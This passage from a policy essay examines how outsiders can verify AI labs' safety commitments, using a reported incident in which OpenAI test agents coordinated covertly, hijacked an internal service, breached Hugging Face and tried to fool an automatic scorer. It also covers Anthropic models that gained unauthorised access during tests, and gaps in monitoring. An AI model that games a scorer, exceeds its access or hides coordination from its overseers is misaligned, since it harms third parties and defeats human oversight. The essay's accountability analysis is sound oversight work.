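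OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company widely uses a model with High hacking ability internally. In February, OpenAI argued that this rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy. It could hardly say the same of agents that had pursued their own plans for days, though it could still argue that a test doesn't count as "deployment", the term the framework uses.

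If the commitment covered tests, OpenAI breached it. If it did not, a run of tens of thousands of agents fell outside it. That would also be drift, because OpenAI's tests had become far more dangerous since it wrote the rule in April 2025, when it had not yet treated any model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI could prevent the same dispute next time by specifying in its rewritten framework whether tests count.

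OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate calls for caution because OpenAI had improved the system after the attack, using what it had learned about this behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, staff investigated an alert, understood that agents were using an improvised message board, and let the run continue.

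The other relevant commitment was about responding to incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI's survey answer that its goal was to respond "in a rapid, coordinated way". By its own account, OpenAI fell short. One team saw the agents' messages in May and responders saw them again in June, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Still, it would be hard to call this a breach, because OpenAI stated a goal rather than a promise, and "rapid" sets no deadline.

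OpenAI has since adopted a rule that is much easier to check. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because the rule specifies who must act, the trigger, the action and the deadline, an outsider could ask for the times of the alert and the pause after the next incident.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it restarted the tests two days later. It had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents still tended to look for new ones. This gives Bonta's claim some support, even allowing for hindsight and the many false alarms a large company gets. The choice of victim was harder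 to predict. OpenAI found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but its report doesn't make clear whether anyone noticed at the time.

### What the outside assessment could not cover

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of what the agents did. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

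The assessment covers OpenAI in much less detail. The company limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. The alarm of 27 June fell within those dates, but how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to change were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR wrote that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed apart from what the report notes. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers did a good job but that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question.

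METR disclosed other weaknesses. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers. METR also wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and acknowledged that this had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report to judge whether OpenAI kept its commitments.

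Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. The assessment partly fills that gap. METR found that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one intended way of solving each task, so the agents broke a rule OpenAI had given them.

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk as a result. Mission Local also describes a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Labs that have disclosed no such incidents may still have had them, since some may never have searched their records.

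### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires labs to report only a "critical safety incident". The text at Counsel Stack defines the term in four clauses, and an event that meets any one of them qualifies.

| Clause in SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone gains "unauthorized access to" a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury" | Not met. There were no reported deaths or injuries |
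| 2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Not met. A cyberattack without human oversight is the right type of event, but the harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| 3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Not met. OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported deaths or injuries |
| 4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception | Arguable |

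At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The office is right about the first three clauses, which all depend on actual harm. The California State Assembly analysis of September 2025 describes how lawmakers had narrowed the reportable incidents toward cases of actual harm.

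The fourth clause is less clear. It has an exclusion that appears in no other clause and covers only tests designed to bring out deception. METR reads it the same way in its guide to AI regulations. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

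The dispute would then be about whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained actions the agents had faked. But these were small trials, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers as well as the automatic scorer. However, OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. The state's conclusion is defensible, but a lawyer could have argued the opposite.

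The attack fell outside the definition, so OpenAI had no duty to report it to the state or the public. California must produce yearly summaries of incidents from January 2027, but the first doesn't have to include the attack.

### Proposals to widen the law

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53, California's AI law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI would count only conduct that "could bypass" another organisation's security and expose its confidential information as a serious incident.

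That wording would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the unauthorised internet access in May or the takeover of OpenAI's own service that staff found on 5 July, because neither necessarily involved a third party's secrets, though the word "could" leaves some room to argue otherwise. Under this wording, the state would learn of an attack but might never hear about the earlier warnings, which are what suggest drift.

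A version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by treating a loss of control as a critical incident even if it harmed nobody. Under that rule, a lab might have to report the takeover of an internal service before its agents reached an outside company. The drawback is that labs would file more reports, many of them about minor events, and an office would have to sort through them.

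Calvin welcomed OpenAI's specific request, because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before release. But he found it "a little funny" that the company presented itself as a supporter of SB 53, given how it had behaved during the debate over the bill. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider noted that the request lets OpenAI advertise how powerful its unreleased models are and take credit for restraint. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that companies can't complain about a reckless race while fighting sensible rules. These criticisms are reasons to doubt OpenAI's motives, but they don't show that the amendment is bad, and its narrow wording is the more serious problem.

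OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

The state has done more outside the legislature. On the day of the August hearing, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced a programme to help state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure use AI to defend against cyberattacks. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general opened his investigation in September, the month of Newsom's order on AI safety regulations, and that OpenAI was still revealing more activity by rogue agents around the time of the subpoena.

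California sued OpenAI on 16 November, seeking court-ordered changes at the company, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A subpoena or a lawsuit can reveal the internal record of a single event, but neither gives the state regular information about later events.

### Why counts mislead

If lawmakers widen the definition, labs will file more reports, and people will be tempted to count them. A count is a poor measure of safety because it depends on three numbers:

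*reports = events × share detected × share reported*

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Events | Share detected | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 20% | 50% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 150 | 60% | 80% | 72 |
| Year 3 | 300 | 5% | 80% | 12 |

In the second year, the lab improves its monitoring and becomes more open. Reports more than triple, even though events fall by a quarter. A newspaper that compared the two years' report totals would wrongly accuse the lab of becoming more dangerous.

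Drift is harder to spot in the third year, because the lab cuts the staff who watch its models and detects only one event in 20. The number of events doubles, but reports fall by five sixths. The lab could truthfully announce its lowest total ever while being seriously short of monitoring staff.

An outsider can sometimes estimate the missing numbers by comparing two lists of events. Suppose a lab's monitors find 30 events in a year and outsiders find 20, with 12 on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60 percent. If they caught 60 percent of all events, there were about 50 in total. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations.

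The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, but a dramatic event is more likely to appear on both. This makes the monitors look better than they are and the estimated total too low. The comparison also requires outsiders to have their own list. Victims like Hugging Face can supply part of one, but outsiders don't see events that stay inside the lab.

### Aircraft, medical devices and cars

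Aviation has the best-known system for encouraging people to report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach to the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA.

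The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the reports. It removes names before sharing them, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

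The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives more than 8,000. Airline travel became far safer over the same period, so the rise in reports doesn't show that flying became more dangerous. NASA warns against using the database to infer how common a problem is.

The aviation reporting system is good at finding hazards, but it was not designed to expose companies that break their promises. Its reports omit names, so a reader can learn that crews are misreading a certain instruction but not which airline has cut its training. California's yearly summary of AI incidents will have the same limit, and the state's law lacks the protection that led pilots to report.

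In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of less than 1 percent of medical device problems in hospitals. The more serious the problem, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. At a reporting rate of 1 percent, 50 reports could mean 5,000 problems. If the rate rose to 2 percent, the number of reports would double even if the number of problems stayed the same.

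Exemptions can hide problems even after companies report them. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the FDA had let some manufacturers send reports to a database the public could not see. For 2016, the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public figures could reasonably have thought the staplers were reliable. California's confidential reports could mislead people in the same way if they treated the lack of public incidents as evidence of safety.

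General Motors failed to properly analyze a defect in the ignition switch of some of its small cars. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM recalled 2.6 million of these cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had much of the evidence seven years earlier. In 2007 one of its officials proposed an investigation into airbags that failed to open, citing 29 complaints, 14 field reports and four fatal crashes. A panel at the agency saw no clear trend and declined to open one. The agency also had a report on a fatal crash from a Wisconsin state trooper, who noted that the ignition had apparently moved out of position and that the airbags had not opened. The agency's staff did not connect the two problems, partly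 because they didn't fully understand how the airbags worked.

More reports of the same kind might not have helped, because an airbag failure and a stalled engine looked like separate problems. AI incidents could be just as hard to connect. Someone who read about OpenAI's June alarm, its July outage and the attack on Hugging Face in three separate reports might classify them as a network problem, a service failure and a hack. Readers would see the pattern only if each report referred to the earlier ones.

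GM also knew about the switch long before it told the regulator. American carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, and GM paid a $35 million penalty in 2014 for reporting late. The regulator could establish the delay only by finding out when GM employees had learned of the problem.

### Three fields that would reveal drift

California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. If the attack on Hugging Face had qualified, OpenAI could have answered truthfully in a few lines. "From 11 to 13 July, models under test broke into another company's systems" would have covered most of it. An official would have learned almost nothing from those answers about whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

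Three more fields would have made the report much more revealing.

| Field | What OpenAI could have written | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of discovery | First signs in late May; alarm on 27 June; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Slow detection or a late report |
| Commitment affected | Safeguards against misalignment in internal use; the monitors did not run on these tests | A breach, a narrowed reading or uncovered activity |
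| Earlier warnings | 27 June: run continued. 5 July: service taken offline, tests resumed on 7 July | A response process that existed on paper but did not work |

The date of discovery needs a strict definition, since a lab can claim that it had not discovered an incident until it fully understood it. California's 15-day limit starts at discovery. A report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, if the limit ran from the alarm of 27 June, but not until 4 August if it ran from 20 July. A form could avoid the dispute by asking both when any employee or monitoring tool first recorded a sign of the problem and when the lab recognised it as an incident.

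A lab's first answers will often be wrong, as OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive was. California allows a lab to amend its report but doesn't require it to. If OpenAI had filed a report in July, it could have permanently left out the earlier warnings. Requiring labs to file a final version, as Europe does, would fix this.

Lawyers will resist the field about commitments, because an entry there could amount to admitting a violation. The form could instead ask for facts: which commitments the lab considered, what each required, and what the lab did. A lab that thinks none applied would have to say so and explain why, and officials could compare its reasons with other labs' reasons.

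Lawmakers could also adapt the bargain that worked for pilots. A lab that reported promptly and listed every warning it knew of would face a lower penalty for an unintentional breach. It would face the full penalty if a warning it had left out later turned up in court or in an employee's testimony.

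## Filings, court records and staff testimony

An AI lab's accountants, lawyers, executives and former employees also leave records that bear on its safety promises. These records can include facts a lab would probably leave out of a system card, such as a refused request for computing power. Lying in some of them is a crime, whereas California can seek at most $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk. The prison terms below are the maximums under federal law.

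| Record | What it can show | How often it appears | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's tax return | Changes in the stated mission | Yearly, as late as November of the following year | Three years in prison for knowingly signing a false return |
| Share prospectus | Business risks, past incidents, who controls the company | Once, followed by yearly and quarterly reports | Investors can recover losses; five years in prison if wilful |
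| Public benefit report | What the lab counts as success | Yearly, in Anthropic's case | None of its own; general laws against deception apply |
| Court testimony | Private decisions and disagreements | Only if someone sues, often years later | Five years in prison for perjury |
| Answers to a regulator | Internal records of incidents and safeguards | Only during an investigation, usually in confidence | Five years in prison for a deliberate lie |
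| Staff accounts | Skipped tests, missing resources, pressure from managers | Unpredictably | Usually none, apart from a possible defamation suit |

### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

American charities must describe their mission each year on a tax return, Form 990. The IRS can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption (Willison, 2026). In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison, a software developer, compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

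In its 2016 mission statement, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the part about openness in 2018. In 2021 it said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added the word "safely" to its promise to benefit humanity. For 2024, it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That sentence omits both safety and the earlier claim to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

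Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the deletion after the form came out in November 2025. The word "safely" had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although OpenAI had used "safe" since 2016, so Fortune (2026) was wrong to report that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still has the longer text, so anyone can check the change against it.

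The new wording is weak evidence of drift. A mission statement has no trigger or deadline, and the new sentence closely matches one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also contains separate safety pledges. OpenAI could have switched to its usual wording without changing how it treats safety. The deletion of the financial clause is more informative because it accompanied OpenAI's restructuring into a business whose investors share in the profits.

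Anthropic isn't a charity and files no such return. Willison (2026) traced its stated purpose through incorporation documents that another researcher had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 that purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and it is now to do so for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither version includes the word "safety", so a reader who treats its absence as damning for OpenAI should judge Anthropic's wording by the same standard.

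### Why liability to investors changes the text

Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share offering on 26 October 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can recover losses caused by a prospectus that contains a materially false statement or omits a fact readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have their own reasons to question what the prospectus says.

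If a falsehood came to light and pushed the shares 10 percent below the offering price, investors could claim about $8.1 billion, more than 8,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

Investors sue companies for hiding a danger or promising too much, but hardly ever for sounding too gloomy. Lawyers therefore add warnings freely and remove promises. A sentence such as "our safeguards may fail" would appear in a lab's prospectus whether or not the lab had drifted, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of drift is close to 1.

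A disclosure that something has happened is more useful than a warning that it may, and the law gives companies a reason to include it. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that it had told investors user data "may" be misused when the company knew a developer had already misused it. An outsider can check an AI lab the same way by listing each event its filings say "may" happen, then searching its risk reports or incident reports for evidence that it already has.

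### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that its models' abilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures. It also warned that misaligned models in internal use "could undermine" its research, including its safety research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

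Anthropic was more specific about past events, disclosing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Investors could have a legal claim if that proved false, which makes the statement more credible than the same words in a blog post.

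A stock market filing can also contain safety news that is missing from the lab's policy page, as when Anthropic said in November that it had met its AI research threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a frontier model. Circumstances may have changed, but the prospectus had made the company look less willing to hold back than it proved to be. Cautious legal text can therefore also understate a company's commitment to safety, and an outsider shouldn't treat a missing promise in a prospectus as drift.

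The prospectus is more reliable on who could change the lab's commitments. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If Anthropic reduces the Trust's powers, its filings should show the change.

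Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic said little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The objection points to a limit of securities law, which requires a lab to tell investors about facts that matter to a reasonable investor. A skipped safety test may not qualify if it never affects sales or leads to a lawsuit.

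Outsiders can already compare two versions of Anthropic's IPO filing, the confidential draft submitted on 1 June and the October filing. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), the SEC requires companies to publish such drafts at least 15 days before they start presenting the shares to investors. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between the two filings, so any new safety language in the October version might show what Anthropic's lawyers learned from the attack. Annual reports will allow the same comparison, though research on changed wording in company reports suggests that few investors will make it.

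### A report with no fixed promises

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Delaware law requires such a company to tell shareholders at least every two years how it has served that purpose, but lets the board choose the standards for judging this. Anthropic has also promised a public report every year.

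Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five aims it chose itself. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". In her foreword, company president Daniela Amodei offers "concrete proof of our progress", including more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security workers found with Claude and a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases that an aid group spotted in Burkina Faso.

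Those achievements may be valuable, but they are not evidence about drift. A lab that had skipped half its promised tests could report the same software flaws and the same pneumonia cases. The aims also describe the state of the world, so Anthropic could break its own rules in a year when AI safety as a whole improved. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026).

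The Trust's closing commentary may become the most useful part, because the trustees have no financial stake in the company. If they named the commitments Anthropic had missed, readers could compare them from year to year. Few people could act on the commentary in court, though. Delaware lets only shareholders, not customers, sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. In a listed company they need shares worth about $2 million, which a pension fund could hold.

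### What came out in court

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and several insiders testified under oath.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition about the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. According to The Verge, she said Sam Altman had told her that the legal department thought a new model didn't need the board's review, and she said his statement was untrue. Her account does not by itself establish that the model went without review. TechCrunch reported that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described another case, in which Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it.

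An outsider could not have learned of either episode from a system card. Both concern whether OpenAI followed its own review process, which anyone looking for a breach needs to know. But Murati left the company in September 2024, so the public heard her sworn account at least a year and a half after the event she described. By then, OpenAI had replaced the models involved.

Several witnesses may also depend on the same source. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed in a 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said most of its screenshots came from Murati. A reader who multiplied the likelihood ratios for the memo and Murati's testimony as if the two were independent would become too confident.

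The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Court records from such a case are still useful, but each side chooses the emails and witnesses it thinks will help it win. Musk's lawyers, for example, had no reason to look for times when OpenAI's review process worked.

### What the Federal Trade Commission has asked for

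The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

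The public therefore knows that the investigation exists and roughly what it covers. The companies' documents and answers are confidential, and may remain so if the FTC closes the case without suing or settling. A subpoena is also weak evidence of drift, because the agency can issue one without showing that a company did anything wrong.

The investigation could matter more than California's law for promises that don't concern catastrophes. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about almost anything, including a safeguard it advertised but didn't use. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

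### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Ten months later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised amount.

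The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the following four years, the pledge would cover 20 units, or 2 percent of the total. A reader who remembered only "20 percent" would expect 200. If the 20 units were spread evenly over the four years, about 4 would have been due by the time the team closed. OpenAI could have argued that the rest would come later, but dissolving the team made that hard to believe.

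If the reporting is right, OpenAI breached its commitment by giving the team too few resources, and none of its safety documents would have revealed this. The company could have published accurate system cards and followed its framework throughout those ten months. To detect the shortfall, an outsider would have needed to know OpenAI's total computing power in July 2023 and to have a regular record of how much the team received.

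Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate computing power. The company gives a snapshot of all three from its own operations and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

Revealing a shortfall requires a series of figures and a promise to compare them with. If a lab raises its computing power for safety from 10 units to 15 while its total grows from 100 to 300, safety's share falls from 10 percent to 5. That would break a promise to maintain the share but not a promise to increase the amount. The lab also decides what counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could raise its safety figure by relabelling product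 work as safety work.

Staff numbers are also hard to interpret on their own. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security in November will be easier to judge if the company says how many people did that work before the transfer and how many still do it a year later.

### The silence of former staff

Many of Leike's former colleagues had reason to fear speaking out as he did about computing power. Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred people from revealing the agreements' existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

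Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI released former staff from the terms and stopped using them. The threat of taking back shares could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

Suppose ten people who know of a broken promise leave a lab, and each decides independently whether to speak. If each has a 40 percent chance of speaking, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. If such an agreement cuts each person's chance to 4 percent, the chance that all ten stay silent rises to 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 percent. Outsiders can therefore draw some comfort from the silence of former staff, but almost none if those staff could lose their savings by speaking. Any lab that wants credit for a lack of complaints should publish the standard terms it offers departing staff.

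Staff who speak out may not be typical. Someone who resigns in protest probably thinks worse of the lab than those who stay, and may join a competitor, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic. Those who stay may be biased too, since they often own shares and depend on the lab for their careers. Leaks are also selective, because the source chooses which messages to show a reporter. Specific claims are therefore more useful than general ones, because they can be checked against other evidence. For example, records could confirm or disprove Leike's complaint about computing power, while his complaint that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" was an opinion.

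### Whom California protects

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers. According to CalMatters, it covers people whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and large labs must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who is protected and weakened safeguards critics had sought. The criticism is fair, because the person who discovers a problem may not work on safety. An engineer might notice that a setting had turned off a filter, or a contractor might notice that a model answered questions it should have refused. Someone in either position could have spotted the failure of Anthropic's weapons filters.

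However, the gap is smaller than "illusion" suggests. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. A large lab violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published framework, so an ordinary engineer who reported such a breach to the state should have some protection. Contractors still lack protection, as do employees who report something dangerous but legal, such as a risky activity the framework doesn't cover.

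Nobody outside the government can tell how often staff have used the new rules, because staff reports to the state are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

Labs also run their own reporting channels. Anthropic has one for emergencies, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each year, a lab could publish how many reports it received, which commitments they concerned and how many it upheld, without identifying anyone. A low number could mean that staff had little to report or were afraid to report it, so the lab would also need an outsider to survey staff anonymously about whether they had seen a violation and not reported it.

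## Who reads the disclosures and who checks them

A disclosure can restrain a lab only if someone who reads it can tell whether it is true and has some power over the lab. Hardly any readers of AI safety documents meet both conditions.

| Reader | What they can understand | What they can verify | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs | The wording of promises and how it changes | One published text against another | Whether to make a public complaint |
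| Journalists | Clear breaches and disputes, often with an expert's help | Whatever sources and leaked documents confirm | Which stories the public hears |
| Researchers | Test methods and results | Released models, and internal ones if the lab agrees | What verdict to publish |
| Regulators | As much as their specialists can explain | Internal records, by subpoena | Whether to sue, fine or, in Europe, restrict a model |
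| Business customers | Contracts and suppliers' answers to their questions | What the supplier agrees to show them | Whether to buy |
| Investors | Financial filings | Audited accounts, but little about safety | Whether to fund the lab |
| Staff | Internal documents and practice | What they have seen themselves | Whether to join, stay or speak out |

Watchdog groups read the disclosures most closely but have the least power. The Midas Project, for example, could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card, but it couldn't inspect the company's monitoring logs. Its complaint could have consequences for OpenAI only if journalists, customers or the attorney general took it up.

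Technical findings sometimes reach policymakers quickly. METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and within two weeks NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessment had prompted calls for new regulation.

Regulators can demand records that no other outsider can get, but they need staff who understand those records, and few people do. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) repeats an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California. The labs hire from the same small group. One contributor to the Carnegie report on California's law by Ziosi and others now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic and a third at OpenAI.

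Investors have more power over a lab than most readers of its disclosures do, but they may use it against safety. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that labs would discard their frameworks once they became inconvenient, because those funding enormous training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced a six-week delay in November, which is slight evidence against this prediction, but an open-ended pause would cost much more.

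Job applicants may have more influence on labs than customers do. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in those practices. His account flatters the company he runs, but it fits what economists would expect, since labs compete hard for a small number of researchers.

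Current staff know more than any outsider, but they also risk more by speaking. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of letting labs supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he isn't neutral. Dismissals can have many causes, but seeing one may keep colleagues quiet whatever the cause was.

### Scorecards

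Most readers will never compare a framework with a system card. A scorecard gives them some of that comparison, reduced to a grade. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on public documents, supplemented by a survey that five of the companies answered. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

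The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models reached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts".

Axios points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views probably affect the grades, especially for "existential safety", which concerns whether a company could keep control of far more capable AI. No company scored above a D+ in that category. But leaving it out raises the simple average of Anthropic's letter grades only from 2.55 to 2.80 (a B is 3) and doesn't change the order of the top three companies. The finding about pauses is harder to dismiss as bias, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

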